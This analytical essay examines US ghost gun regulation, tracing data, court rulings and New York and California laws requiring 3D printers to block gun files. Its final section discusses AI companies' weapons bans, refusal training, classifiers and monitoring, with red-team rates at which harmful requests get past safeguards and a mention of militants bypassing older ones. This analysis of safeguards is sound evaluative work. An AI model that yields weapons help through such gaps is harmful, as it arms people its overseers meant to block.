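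## What did regulating ghost guns achieve in the United States?

Until 2022, people in most American states could buy a nearly finished gun online as a kit, without a background check. The federal government then began to treat these kits as firearms, and cities and campaign groups sued the companies that sold them. Police records from before and after these changes are some of the best evidence on whether rules can limit home-made weapons.

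### How kits avoided tracing

Licensed gun makers in the United States must put a serial number on every firearm, and licensed dealers must run a background check on the buyer and record the sale. When police find a gun at a crime scene, they can send its number to the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which follows the records from the maker to the dealer to the first retail buyer. That buyer may have sold or lost the gun years earlier, but the name gives detectives a lead and helps them spot people who buy guns to resell.

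The law attaches these duties to one part, called the frame on a handgun and the receiver on a long gun. Kit companies sold that part almost finished, along with the other parts. They said it was not yet a firearm, so they sold the kits without licences, serial numbers or background checks. GIFFORDS, a group that campaigns for stricter gun laws, says documented buyers included children and people whose criminal records barred them from owning guns.

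Ghost guns are privately made firearms without serial numbers. People can make them with 3D printers or metalworking machines, but the vast majority of those that police found came from kits. A factory did nearly all the work on a kit and left the last step to the customer. The Trace, a news outlet that covers gun violence, reports that many kits took less than 30 minutes to assemble and required no more skill than flat-pack furniture.

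### What the trace figures measure

American police sent ATF 1,629 suspected privately made firearms in 2017 and 27,490 in 2023, according to ATF's *Privately Made Firearms*, part of a January 2025 study of gun trafficking. ATF calls these submissions traces, but it usually cannot identify the buyer of a gun without a serial number and can only record where police found it.

The figures are not a random sample of guns used in crime. ATF thinks many of the country's roughly 18,000 police agencies hold home-made guns that they never reported. It attributes the increase partly to more guns and partly to officers learning to recognise them, but nobody knows how much each contributed. A few places can also distort the totals. North Dakota, which has fewer than a million people, submitted 980 conversion devices between 2019 and 2023, while Texas, with about 30 million, submitted 985. The most likely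 explanation is one large seizure or one unusually diligent office.

Conversion devices are small parts that make a semi-automatic gun fire continuously. Federal law treats each one as a machine gun even when it isn't installed, so ATF includes them in its count of privately made firearms. Excluding them changes the trend after 2022.

| Year | All privately made firearms traced | Conversion devices | Everything else |
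|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5,926 | 658 | 5,268 |
| 2020 | 8,504 | 148 | 8,356 |
| 2021 | 19,273 | 1,542 | 17,731 |
| 2022 | 27,232 | 2,924 | 24,308 |
| 2023 | 27,490 | 5,816 | 21,674 |

The Trace noted that the total rose by less than 1 percent in 2023, the smallest yearly rise on record. Excluding conversion devices, it fell by 11 percent. The size of that fall is uncertain because ATF's figures for machine guns and conversion devices conflict. Its breakdown by weapon type lists 6,296 for 2022 and 2023 together, while its yearly series gives 8,740. If the yearly series overstates both years in the same proportion, the fall was about 7 percent.

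Ghost guns were still a small share of the guns police asked to have traced. Smoking Gun's *New ATF Data Shows Surge in Ghost Guns, Switches, and Silencers*, an article on a website critical of the gun industry, reports that police made 337,903 trace requests in total in 2017 and 521,559 in 2022, so privately made firearms rose from 0.5 percent of requests to 5.2 percent. GIFFORDS cites police departments where ghost guns made up as much as 41 percent of crime guns, but that is far from typical.

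Most ghost guns that police traced had no recorded link to a shooting. Of the 92,702 traces from 2017 to 2023, ATF linked about 1,700 to homicide-related offences and 4,100 to other violent crimes, or roughly one in 16 overall.

The figures do not show how many of the guns were 3D-printed, because ATF sorted them by type, such as pistol or rifle, and not by how they were made. In August 2024 it changed its tracing software to make printed guns easier for police to report, so any later rise in the national count of printed guns will partly reflect better records.

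### The 2022 rule, state laws and lawsuits

ATF's rule, which took effect on 24 August 2022, made clear that a kit or an unfinished frame counts as a firearm if someone could "readily" turn it into a working one. Companies that make such kits and frames must have a licence, mark their products with serial numbers, and run background checks on buyers. A licensed dealer who takes in a home-made gun must also mark it with a serial number.

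The rule did not ban making guns at home. Anyone who may legally own a gun can still buy a kit and finish it. According to TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026), ATF says people may also 3D-print guns for their own use if a metal detector would find them, and generally don't have to mark them.

At least 17 states and the District of Columbia had their own ghost gun laws by January 2025. Some require serial numbers on parts, while others cover possession, sale, manufacture or printing.

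Philadelphia sued Polymer80, the country's largest maker of ghost gun kits, and another supplier, JSD Supply, and settled for $1.3 million. GIFFORDS and officials in California sued three more companies, which agreed to pay a total of $675,000 and stop selling unmarked parts in the state.

Polymer80 made more than 88 percent of the identifiable ghost guns that police found at crime scenes between 2017 and 2021, according to federal figures cited by The Trace. Its share of all ghost guns was probably lower, because a branded kit is easier to identify than a printed gun. Even so, much of the supply came from this one company. The lawsuits and the new rule both cut into its business, though nobody has shown which did more damage, and it had effectively closed by 2024.

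### How far did recoveries fall?

California, where the problem was worst, had the clearest fall in ghost gun recoveries. Police there recovered nearly 11,000 ghost guns in 2021, almost seven times as many as in 2019. Recoveries then fell for the first time in a decade of records, and by 2023 they were more than 23 percent below the 2021 peak. The Trace also reports a 28 percent fall in the city of Los Angeles between 2022 and 2023.

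Federal data don't match these numbers well. ATF received 21,123 trace requests from California in 2022 and 2023 together, while the state's figures imply fewer than 19,500 recoveries. ATF counts suspected homemade guns, which may explain part of the gap.

The Trace gives counts of ghost gun recoveries for ten other cities, including New York, Philadelphia, Baltimore and Washington. Total recoveries in these cities fell 18 percent, from 2,885 in 2022 to 2,363 in 2023. Without Baltimore, where the published counts and percentage disagree, they fell 15 percent. Some of these figures come from a court brief in which 20 cities defended the federal rule, so places where recoveries kept rising may be missing.

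The timing of the decline varied locally. San Diego County recovered 207 ghost guns in 2022, 22 percent fewer than the year before, then 210 in 2023 and 129 in 2024, according to Times of San Diego (2025). Most of 2022 had passed before the federal rule took effect, so something else, such as state law or local policing, must have contributed more to that year's fall.

Even a rule that stopped sales completely would probably reduce ghost gun recoveries slowly, because the kits already sold remain in people's homes and cars. Recoveries in California fell 23 percent over two years, or about 12 percent a year. At that pace, they would take more than five years to halve.

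### Did the rules cause the fall?

Murder and gun homicide fell sharply across the country in 2023 and 2024. Police recover fewer guns when there is less crime, so the number of ghost guns recovered would have fallen even without new rules. Their share of all recovered guns is a better measure of the rules' effect.

In California, ghost guns made up about 18 percent of crime guns in 2021, which implies that police also recovered around 50,000 guns with serial numbers. The Trace reports that recoveries of guns with serial numbers stayed fairly stable. If so, ghost guns' share fell to about 14 percent in 2023. Nationally, their share of trace requests, excluding conversion devices, fell from 4.7 percent in 2022 to 4.3 percent in 2023. A general fall in crime does not explain why ghost guns declined faster than other guns.

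If state laws had made a large difference, traces should have grown more slowly in states that passed them. The table compares ATF's yearly averages for some of the places with the most traces.

| Places | Traces a year, 2017–2021 | Traces a year, 2022–2023 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, with a law | 4,175 | 10,562 | 2.5 times |
| New York, Maryland, Illinois and Washington, DC, with laws by 2022 | 1,073 | 4,602 | 4.3 times |
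| Texas, Florida, Pennsylvania and North Carolina, without one | 948 | 4,895 | 5.2 times |

(ATF prints 5,218 as California's earlier average, apparently because it divided by four years instead of five.)

Growth was slower where states had laws, but this is weak evidence that the laws worked. California's boom began earlier, so it had less room to grow. Florida submitted more conversion devices than any other state, 1,942 over five years, which inflates the figure for the third group. The federal rule was in force for only four months of one year in the later period and for all of the other. Buyers could also carry kits across state lines, which would hide some of the effect of a state's law. A proper test would need yearly figures for each state, adjusted for conversion devices and the date of each law.

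Sales dropped steeply. David Pucino, legal director at the GIFFORDS Law Center, told The Trace that if most customers had been hobbyists who enjoyed the work, a background check would not have driven them away. He concludes that many customers wanted to avoid the check or the serial number. That is plausible, but some lawful hobbyists may also have disliked the paperwork or a record of their purchase, and sales may have fallen partly because the biggest supplier had gone out of business.

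The evidence supports the claim that regulation made kits harder to buy and reduced ghost guns' share of the guns police found. It is much harder to credit the rules with the fall in violence. About 113 million new guns entered the American market between 2017 and 2023, so a criminal who could not get a kit had many other sources, including theft and friends with clean records. Losing ghost guns, which were a few percent of the supply, would hardly change the number of armed people, but it would leave police with more guns they could trace.

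### From kits to printed guns

People can get around a rule on kits by printing a frame, since no seller is involved who could run a background check. Everytown (2025), another group that campaigns for stricter gun laws, found that recoveries of Polymer80 guns in 52 cities fell by 43 percent between 2022 and 2024. Over five years, recoveries of printed guns rose by nearly 1,000 percent in the 20 cities with figures for the whole period.

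A 1,000 percent rise means eleven times as many, which can still be a small number. Everytown's announcement does not include the starting count, but printed guns were rare in 2020. If the 20 cities had found 30 that year, they would have found 330 in 2024. Police also became better at recognising printed guns during those years.

Everytown has an interest in both numbers because it says it led the efforts that preceded Polymer80's decline, and it uses the rise in printed guns to argue for its next campaign. The figures come from police departments, so this interest does not make them wrong, but it explains why the announcement gives the rise as a percentage.

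A rough calculation suggests that printing has replaced only some of the lost kits. Police traced 21,122 Polymer80 pistols in 2022 and 2023, or about 10,600 a year. If the 43 percent fall held nationally, police would have found about 4,500 fewer Polymer80 guns a year by 2024. Printed guns would have to number in the thousands to offset that drop. They may still reach that level, because printers have become cheaper and designs have improved, as Veillon found.

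Criminals already use printed guns. Police say that the man who killed the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in New York in 2024 probably used one, according to ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026). In 2021 agents in Wisconsin searched the basement of a convicted felon who was printing guns and trading some for methamphetamine. The felon was sentenced to 46 months in prison. In Ohio, investigators examining racist extremism among current and former members of the National Guard found two people making and selling home-made guns, one of whom had a 3D printer. The other was sentenced to 71 months.

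Neither prosecution needed the 2022 rule. Federal law already barred felons from having guns and banned unlicensed dealing. ATF opened 316 trafficking investigations involving home-made guns between 2017 and 2021, and almost two-thirds of those with a known channel involved unlicensed dealing. Police can still catch people who print guns for sale, because selling exposes them to customers and informants. A person who prints one gun and keeps it is much harder to find. New York passed a law in 2026 that could require 3D printers to block the printing of guns.

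### The rule in the courts

Gun owners and companies challenged the federal rule almost at once. Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, found it unlawful, and an appeals court agreed that the 1968 Gun Control Act covers only complete firearms and finished frames or receivers. The Supreme Court let the government enforce the rule while the case continued.

On 26 March 2025 the Supreme Court reversed the decision by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*. According to AmmoLand's *DOJ Reverse Course Again on Frames & Receivers Rule, New Rewrite Coming* (2026), an article on a gun-rights news site, Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that words such as "weapon" and "frame" can refer to unfinished objects meant for that use. Because the challengers had attacked the rule as a whole, the Court only had to find that it lawfully covered some products. The Court left open challenges over particular products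 and did not consider whether the rule violated the Constitution.

The Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, and Defense Distributed, a company that sells unfinished gun parts, then went back to O'Connor with constitutional arguments. On 17 August 2026 he ruled for them on two grounds, according to Reuters' *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, US judge rules* (2026).

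The first ground was the Second Amendment right to keep and bear arms. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required governments that restrict this right to show that the restriction fits the country's historical tradition. The Justice Department pointed to colonial laws on testing gun barrels and storing gunpowder. O'Connor rejected the comparison because those laws were meant to prevent explosions and faulty goods, while the ATF rule is meant to help police trace guns and keep them from people barred from owning them. He added that making guns at home had been common in early America.

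The second ground was vagueness. ATF weighs eight factors, including time, expertise, equipment and cost, to decide whether someone could "readily" finish a part. O'Connor found that this test leaves people unsure when a piece of metal or plastic becomes a firearm and gives the agency too much discretion.

The order only stops ATF from enforcing the disputed definitions against Defense Distributed and against current and future members of the foundation, and it covers a handful of the company's frames, kits and parts. NRA-ILA, the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, accepts in *SCOTUS Statutory Ruling Not the Final Word on Biden-Era “Frame or Receiver* (2026) that the relief is limited to the parties, but calls the ruling a roadmap for later challenges. O'Connor also rejected three claims under the law that governs how agencies make rules, according to The Firearm Blog's *Federal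 Judge Rules Biden-Era ‘Ghost Gun’ Rule Unconstitutional*.

Supporters of the rule argue that it only subjects kits to the checks that already apply to every other gun sold in a shop. GIFFORDS warns that without it, people barred from owning guns could again buy untraceable ones. Opponents reply that Congress never wrote such a rule, that ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, and that it burdens private gunmaking, a craft older than the country.

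The vagueness objection is strongest for borderline items, such as a printed block that still needs hours of work, because ATF doesn't say how to weigh its eight factors. It is much weaker for a kit that takes half an hour to finish. O'Connor's historical argument is also weaker for kits, because his history concerns people who made their own guns. A company does most of the work on a kit, and federal law has long regulated companies that sell guns. Higher courts may still side with O'Connor, since they have often demanded close historical parallels.

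The Justice Department had defended the rule in court even under President Trump. On 23 August, Washington Examiner's *DOJ silence in major gun cases tests Second Amendment advocates’ trust* (2026) reported that the administration was still considering an appeal. The government normally has 60 days to appeal, so the deadline would have fallen in mid-October, but no news of an appeal had emerged by early December. CBS News' *Trump ordered DOJ not to appeal ruling that loosened limits* (2026) later reported that Trump had ordered the department not to appeal a different Texas ruling, which concerned other weapons.

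The government may also change the rule itself. AmmoLand reported in April 2026 that the department planned to rewrite it. The following month, ATF's *New Era of Reform Questions and Answers* described a legal review that was still under way and might end without change. If the federal rule is withdrawn, state laws would remain, though opponents could challenge them on the same grounds.

### Would the same approach work against insurgents?

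The American rules worked, to the extent they did, because they bound sellers. Kit companies had websites, bank accounts and a business to lose, and the government could take away their licences or profits. Courts enforced the settlements, and police could arrest people who kept selling. One company dominated the market, so its closure removed much of the supply.

Few of these conditions hold where insurgents fight. Myanmar's resistance bought its printers and drones from sellers in other countries, often through smugglers, and Myanmar's army could not sue them. In the Sahel, governments do not control much of the land where armed groups trade. A law on serial numbers would also do little there, because fighters do not expect police to trace their rifles. Investigators can still use marks on weapons to find out whose stocks they came from, as Conflict Armament Research did in the Sahel, but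 they identify a careless army or a corrupt official this way more often than the fighter.

Insurgents are also more determined than most kit buyers. The rule deterred many Americans by adding a background check and some paperwork to buying a kit, when they could easily get another gun instead. A militia with no other source of weapons will accept far more trouble, including high prices and months of delay.

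The closest equivalent in a war is a producer country restricting its own exporters, as China did with drone parts for Myanmar. Like the American rule on kits, China's limits made a convenient supply harder to get without ending it. But China's government could control its factories and its border, and it had its own reasons to want the rebels weaker.

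## Can 3D printers be made to refuse to print guns?

The federal rule on kits does little to restrict people who print guns at home. In 2026 New York and then California passed laws aimed at the printers. Both laws depend on firearm-blocking technology, software or firmware (a machine's built-in program) that checks each print job and blocks it if it looks like a gun part.

### What the software checks, and where

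A check can run in the slicer, the program that prepares a design file for printing, or in the printer itself. The slicer has the complete shape, while the printer receives only a long list of movements. *Print Blocking Won't Work* (2026), from EFF, a digital-rights group that opposes both laws, notes that the printer follows these instructions with no information about the object as a whole.

*C3PO* (2018), an early engineering paper on the problem, proposed two ways to check for weapons at the printer. In the first, a separate module turns the printing instructions back into images and stops the job if it recognises a weapon. Because the instruction files are usually huge, the paper also suggested putting three cameras inside the printer to recognise the object as it takes shape. Cameras can identify a part only after some of it has been printed, and they would add to the cost of a machine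 that sells for as little as $250.

Where the check happens also affects how much freedom the owner keeps. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047* (2026), an analysis of a June draft of the state's bill, describes two designs. In one, the printer's firmware checks every set of instructions it receives, which requires more computing power in a cheap machine. In the other, a single approved slicer does the checking and the printer accepts work only from it, so the owner can't choose other software.

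Supporters of blocking gun prints often cite banknotes as a precedent. *Blocking the Blueprint* (Veilleux-Lepage, 2024) describes how Photoshop blocks the editing of images of money and how most modern photocopiers stop when they detect a pattern of small circles on a note. But central banks put that pattern there, and people who design illegal guns have no reason to mark their files, so a printer has to recognise the part itself.

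### Matching files or recognising shapes

The simplest method compares a file's digital fingerprint with a list of known gun files, so it recognises only exact copies. More advanced methods compare shapes, using either geometry or a neural network trained on examples. Solomon Diamond, an engineering professor at Dartmouth College, compares the idea to a phone app that identifies a tree from a photograph, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

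Columbia University's *An Adversarial Benchmark for Firearm Detection in 3D Printing* compares four methods on 28 designs for pistol conversion devices. The researchers made thousands of altered copies and mixed them with ordinary objects and mechanical parts. Matching exact files did no better than chance, while all three shape-based methods were nearly perfect. The best, which used geometry and no AI, missed two of about 4,000 devices, raised no false alarms on 1,000 harmless files, and took about a tenth of a second per file.

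The test covered one kind of part, and the researchers accept that their methods would miss a new design not in the catalogue. The catalogue would also have to be much larger. Veilleux-Lepage cites a count of more than 2,100 printable gun plans, while Everytown's *Printing Violence* (2025), apparently drawing on the same study, gives more than 1,000 unique files in 2,100 places online. A computer could easily handle a catalogue of either size, but somebody would have to keep adding new designs.

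Filters do much worse when they have to judge whether an unfamiliar shape is dangerous. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generation and Mitigation of Harmful Geometry in Image-to-3D Models*, tested filters for AI models that turn photographs into printable shapes. The harmful objects ranged from knuckledusters to gun parts, and the harmless ones included look-alikes such as toy guns. The shape filter with the best overall score correctly identified only 67.3 percent of the look-alikes as harmless. Three kinds of safeguard used in sequence let through less than 1 percent of the harmful shapes but also blocked about 11 percent of harmless requests. Filters on printers have a narrower task, so these rates do not apply to them directly.

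### A million print jobs

Gun parts are probably a tiny share of what people print, so even software with a low false-alarm rate could block mostly legitimate jobs. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten of every million print jobs are gun parts, and that the software catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everything else. It would block nine gun parts and about 1,000 other jobs, so fewer than one refusal in 100 would be correct.

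Let *b* be the share of jobs that are gun parts, *d* the share of those that the software catches, and *f* the share of other jobs that it wrongly flags. The proportion of refusals that are correct is then *d·b*/(*d·b* + *f*·(1 − *b*)). With ten gun parts per million jobs, raising *d* from 90 to 100 percent would stop only one more part. With *d* at 90 percent, *f* would have to fall to about nine in a million for half of the refusals to be correct. The table keeps these values of *b* and *d* and changes only *f*.

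| Share of innocent jobs wrongly flagged | Innocent jobs blocked per million | Innocent jobs blocked per gun part blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01%, the most that Columbia University's researchers would want | 100 | 11 |
| 0.1%, the example above | 1,000 | 111 |
| 0.3% | 3,000 | 333 |
| 11%, the combined filters of Liu and colleagues | 110,000 | 12,200 |

The third row is included because a test on 1,000 harmless files cannot rule out that case. A filter that wrongly flagged 0.3 percent of jobs would have about a one in 20 chance of passing such a test without a false alarm. The Columbia researchers say that guaranteeing their target rate would take datasets 10 to 100 times larger.

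The burden on an individual owner may be light. If printers wrongly refused 0.1 percent of jobs, someone who prints 200 things a year would be wrongly refused about once every five years. But the errors would not be evenly spread, and someone who designs pipe fittings or metal-style brackets could be refused every week, while someone who makes vases might never be.

An innocent user can tolerate a cancelled job if there is a quick way to appeal, but a report to the police would be far more serious if nearly all such reports were wrong. Neither state's printer rules require these reports.

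### New York and California

New York's law was part of a budget bill that the governor signed on 27 May 2026 (LegiScan, *NY S09005*, 2026). California's AB 2047 passed the state Senate 30 to 10 and the Assembly 60 to 18 (Stevenson, *California AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Passes Legislature, Awaits Governor’s Decision*, 2026). The governor approved it on 26 September.

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
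| Who decides whether blocking is feasible | A working group of experts convened by state agencies | ASTM International, a private standards organisation, and then the state's Department of Justice |
| What would stop the sales ban | The working group reports that blocking is not feasible | ASTM publishes no standard by 1 July 2029 |
| When the ban starts | One year after the state issues its rules | One year after the state issues its rules |
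| Who is exempt | Gunsmiths with both state and federal licences, if the attorney general approves | Makers of props for the entertainment industry, plus any exceptions the department adds |
| Penalty | $5,000 per product for a "gun industry member" | None in the act |

Public.law's *N.Y. Executive Law Section 837-AA* requires New York's working group to convene within 90 days of the law taking effect and report within a year, and then gives the state nine months to write its rules. If the law took effect when the governor signed it and everyone uses all the time allowed, the ban will begin around the end of May 2029. The law also counts computer-controlled milling machines as 3D printers, so it covers workshops that don't do any 3D printing. It allows the state to keep a library of gun files, including scans of seized guns, for companies that develop the software.

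Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 396-EEEE*, as published by Public.law, the attorney general can ask a court to stop unlawful sales and order the money returned, and anyone harmed by a violation can sue. The $5,000 penalty may not apply to a shop that sells only printers, because it is not obvious that such a shop is a "gun industry member."

California's sales ban takes effect only if ASTM publishes a standard for blocking technology that shows blocking is technically feasible. Under the final text of the law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), the Department of Justice must check for such a standard every quarter, starting no later than July 2027. Once it finds one, the department has up to 24 months to issue its own rules, and the ban begins a year after that. If the department finds a standard in July 2027 and takes the full two years, the ban will begin in July 2030.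 If it finds one just before the cut-off in 2029, the ban could begin as late as 2032.

ASTM therefore controls whether the law starts, but the department decides what it finally requires and may add to the standard or depart from it. Lawmakers avoided the technical dispute by leaving it to ASTM, which has no duty to settle it. Stevenson, who writes for a 3D-printing news site, thinks ASTM is very unlikely to publish a standard and that the law would then be "effectively neutered".

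The June draft had a civil penalty of up to $25,000 per violation and made it a misdemeanour to disable the blocking in order to make guns. The final act has neither, so officials would need some other state law to punish a seller.

People who already own printers can go on using them, but it is less clear whether they can resell them. *California will force 3D printer makers to block firearm printing* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes existing machines as exempt. Once the ban begins, however, it covers anyone who sells a printer without the blocking technology. The June draft had an exception for second-hand machines, but the final text does not. The department could restore it by regulation.

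### The case for making it harder

Everytown, the gun-safety group that sponsored the California bill, counts eleven states that generally prohibit 3D-printed guns and six more that require serial numbers on them. Everytown (2025) says that such laws deter people who usually obey the law but do little to stop traffickers, and that bans on sharing designs are hard to enforce everywhere. It therefore concludes that the most effective step would be to make printing a gun impossible.

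Blocking will not make it impossible to print a gun, and the bill's supporters seem to know this. Under the June draft, officials were not to demand perfect detection. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, presented it as consumer protection that has to change with technology. Veilleux-Lepage argues, more modestly and more convincingly, that printing lowered the barrier to making a gun and that blocking would partly restore it. A curious teenager might then give up, even if an expert could get past the barrier.

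Some recent cases involve people of that kind. Everytown's *California Legislature Passes Groundbreaking Legislation to Stop 3D-Printed Guns* (2026) mentions a 16-year-old student in San Diego accused of supplying guns. In San Jose, police found 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns and two printers in an 18-year-old's bedroom. Both apparently used ordinary consumer equipment. However, someone who has already made more than 20 guns has more reason to persist than someone trying to make a first one.

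The collapse in sales of ghost gun kits is the best evidence that small obstacles deter people from making guns, but kit buyers could easily get another gun. No state has yet enforced a blocking rule on printers, so nobody has measured how many people such a rule would deter.

### Objections and replies

Rory Mir of EFF warns in the Associated Press story that the software might flag a harmless pipe or S-shaped wall hook as a gun part. Michael Weinberg, a lawyer who has long written about 3D printing, similarly notes in 3D Printing Industry that mechanical parts often resemble one another. Supporters can point to the Columbia results and to a legal limit on errors, which the June draft required. That answer works for a narrow filter that looks only for known gun parts. A broader filter would catch more new designs but block many more harmless print jobs, and neither state has decided which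 kind it wants.

**Privacy.** Mir warns that sending every design to an online service would expose artists' work and companies' secrets. All3DP's *Lawmakers vs Logic* adds that printers would become monitored devices that no longer work offline. Columbia's researchers ran their whole test on a laptop, which suggests that a check could run on the owner's computer and go online only to update the list of known parts, but neither law requires this. New York's working group will decide whether designs stay private, and in *Don't Repeat NY's 3D Printing Blunder*, Mir (2026) objects that it has no duty to meet in public or to protect consumers.

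Many owners use free, open-source slicers that volunteers maintain and anyone can alter. Techdirt's *California’s 3D Printer Law Would Criminalize Open Source* attacked the misdemeanour in an earlier version of the bill, which lawmakers have since removed. Another worry is that manufacturers could use the rules as an excuse to tie customers to their own software, as some makers of paper printers tie them to expensive ink. The June draft let officials consider designs that work with open-source programs, but the final act leaves the matter to later rules. Supporters have no good reply yet, and Veilleux-Lepage concedes that without legislation it may be impossible to add checks for gun designs to open-source slicers.

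EFF argues that manufacturers would have to buy or develop the blocking software and keep it up to date, then pass the cost on to customers. Owners of older printers might be unable to resell them, which would create waste. Everytown replies that the California law applies to future sales and gives companies time to prepare. This addresses the concern about sudden disruption but not the one about resale.

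Blocking may have little effect on crime. EFF says that people nearly always commit gun violence with commercial firearms. The Association of 3D Printing supports the New York and California measures, but the Associated Press quoted its chair, Bill Decker, as saying "it's not going to work". In *3D Printer Surveillance*, the security expert Bruce Schneier shares the goal but compares blocking to copy protection for music and films, another attempt to stop general-purpose machines from doing one particular thing. NRA-ILA (2025) argues that criminals already ignore gun laws, so a new one would burden only people who obey them.

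The NRA's version is the weakest of these, because a blocking rule binds the manufacturer and doesn't depend on criminals obeying it. EFF's point is harder to answer, because printed guns are a small part of the American supply, so even a very effective rule could prevent only a small part of the violence. Supporters reply that the share is growing. Columbia's researchers report that printed guns made up roughly a tenth of the weapons New York City police seized in 2024. If the share keeps growing, a rule that starts in 2029 or later may be easier to justify then than now.

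Decker estimates that more than 3 million printers are already in use or have been sold worldwide, and neither law changes them. Shooting News Weekly's *Everytown Wants to Keep the Future from Happening* quotes Everytown's suggestion that companies could add blocking to existing machines through routine firmware updates. That would reach many more gunmakers, but it would also restrict printers that people had bought without the restriction.

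**Constitutional rights.** In a statement quoted by the Associated Press, John Commerford of the NRA called making guns at home an American tradition dating from the country's founding. Judge O'Connor accepted a similar history in his August ruling on kits, so opponents will probably use the argument again. EFF regards the software as censorship. Syracuse Law Review's *"Blueprint Blocking" is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* notes that the Supreme Court's decision on kits did not settle whether a design file is closer to protected speech or to a gun component. Weinberg would rather governments punish harmful conduct than restrict a general-purpose tool. Everytown responds that this conduct happens in private, where police seldom find it until a gun turns up.

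Some of these disputes may shrink if institutions switch on blocking voluntarily, as Veilleux-Lepage suggests schools, libraries and universities could. They own the machines, so blocking would not restrict anyone's personal printer, and staff can overrule a mistake within minutes. This would cover only shared printers, but those are the ones a pupil without money is most likely to use. Some of the software already exists. *Software Advances Aim to Curb Illegal 3D Printing of Firearms* describes one system that the printing platform 3DPrinterOS developed with Montclair State University and another from the company Print&Go. All3DP is sceptical of the second, for which it found little more than a press release.

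### Would blocking affect an armed group abroad?

The laws could affect printers sold outside the two states. EFF expects manufacturers to sell the same version of each printer everywhere, since New York is one of the largest consumer markets in the country. If so, a printer that a smuggler buys in Thailand in 2031 might contain software written to comply with New York law. Companies could instead sell printers with blocking software in America and ordinary ones elsewhere. Veilleux-Lepage thinks differences between national laws make a common rule nearly impossible and expects a divided market.

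Even a worldwide rule would leave an organised group with plenty of machines. At the rate reported from Myanmar, about two weeks per gun, one printer makes 26 carbines a year. A hundred old printers, about one in 30,000 of those in Decker's estimate, would make 2,600 a year, more than the generous estimate of 1,800 for all the printed guns in that war. The group would need working second-hand machines and spare parts, which are much easier to find than rifles.

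Blocking would do most against a new group with one student, one printer and no other source of guns, like some of Myanmar's militias in 2021. It would do little against groups with trained machinists, who can make guns without printers. Militias like Myanmar's may also be the groups that outsiders least want to stop, and software cannot distinguish their guns from those of extremists. *Gun Bans Aren't Enough for Everytown, Giffords* (2025), published on the gun-rights site Bearing Arms, points out that people resisting a military junta have been the main users of printed guns in Myanmar.

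Blocking is more likely to work against a small cell or lone attacker in a peaceful country. They tend to buy new consumer equipment from ordinary shops, have no armourer to help them and may abandon a plan that becomes difficult. Stopping them would benefit public safety but have little effect on the balance between states and insurgents.

Drones also mattered far more than printed guns in Myanmar, and neither state's law covers drone parts. A filter for drone parts would work far less well than one for guns, because an armed drone and a farmer's drone can have casings of the same shape.

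## Which other controls would help, and whom would they burden?

Printer blocking covers one kind of machine and, so far, one kind of product. Governments and companies could also place controls on AI models, design files, ammunition, drone parts, finished drones and cross-border trade. A control is more worthwhile if it acts at a chokepoint, if armed groups have no good substitute for what it restricts, and if it puts little burden on other people.

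### AI models run by companies

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bars customers from using the company's Claude models to develop, produce, modify, design or test weapons and explosives. The ban extends to arming a drone, writing targeting software and evading export controls on weapons. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, forbid the development, procurement or use of weapons, explicitly including conventional weapons.

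Both companies' bans apply to licensed gunmakers as well as insurgents. Anthropic says its policy does not exclude any industry, so an arms company could presumably use Claude for its accounts but not to redesign a rifle. However, Anthropic may sign contracts that adapt the restrictions to a government customer's mission, and OpenAI grants approved partners exceptions case by case. An army that a company trusts may therefore get help that the company denies to every non-state armed group, which favours the states that these companies are willing to serve.

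Companies enforce the bans by training the model to refuse harmful requests, giving it further written instructions in their own apps, running classifiers alongside it and monitoring accounts. Anthropic can slow, suspend or close an account that it suspects of breaking the rules. OpenAI trained its newest large model to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

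Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports tests of the first two layers. Testers sent the model harmful requests from 16 areas of the usage policy in seven languages. Its answers were harmless 99.53 percent of the time in Anthropic's own app, and 94.67 percent of the time through the interface that other companies use to build on the model, when it had no written instructions. At those rates, about five of every 1,000 harmful requests would succeed in the app and 53 through the interface.

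If *h* is the harmless rate and the outcomes are independent, a user who makes 20 harmful requests has a 1 − *h*^20 chance of getting at least one harmful answer, which is about 9 percent in the app and 67 percent through the interface. Real failures should be rarer, because Anthropic tested without its classifiers and monitoring and graded strictly. Repeated harmful requests are also easier for monitoring to detect.

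These rates are only a rough guide to how the models handle questions about weapons, because they are averages across 16 areas. Fable 5.1 did worse than the previous release mostly on questions about illegal drugs. The seven languages tested included French and Arabic, which are useful in the Sahel, but not Burmese, Hausa or Spanish.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with prompts written to get past a model's refusals, including some about violence. Half came from an attacking program that OpenAI had not used in training. Astra refused more of the prompts than earlier models did, but the comparison is biased in its favour because the attackers designed the prompts to beat those earlier models. Even so, current safeguards are probably harder to bypass than the ones the Boko Haram members described.

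AI companies have put their strongest safeguards in areas other than manufacturing. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes strong protection against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. It also reports that the model designed three working electronic devices from scratch. The priority is reasonable, since a pathogen could kill far more people than drones built in a workshop.

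Equally strict filters for engineering would also burden ordinary users more. Fable 5.1 refused 0.34 percent of harmless requests on sensitive subjects in the app and none through the interface. A request for a motor bracket looks the same whoever sends it, so a filter would have to refuse many harmless requests to stop a few harmful ones.

Computer security already shows this trade-off. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, in tests of tasks on a computer without the extra safeguards, the model helped with legitimate security work more often than any other model tested, and refused malicious requests less often.

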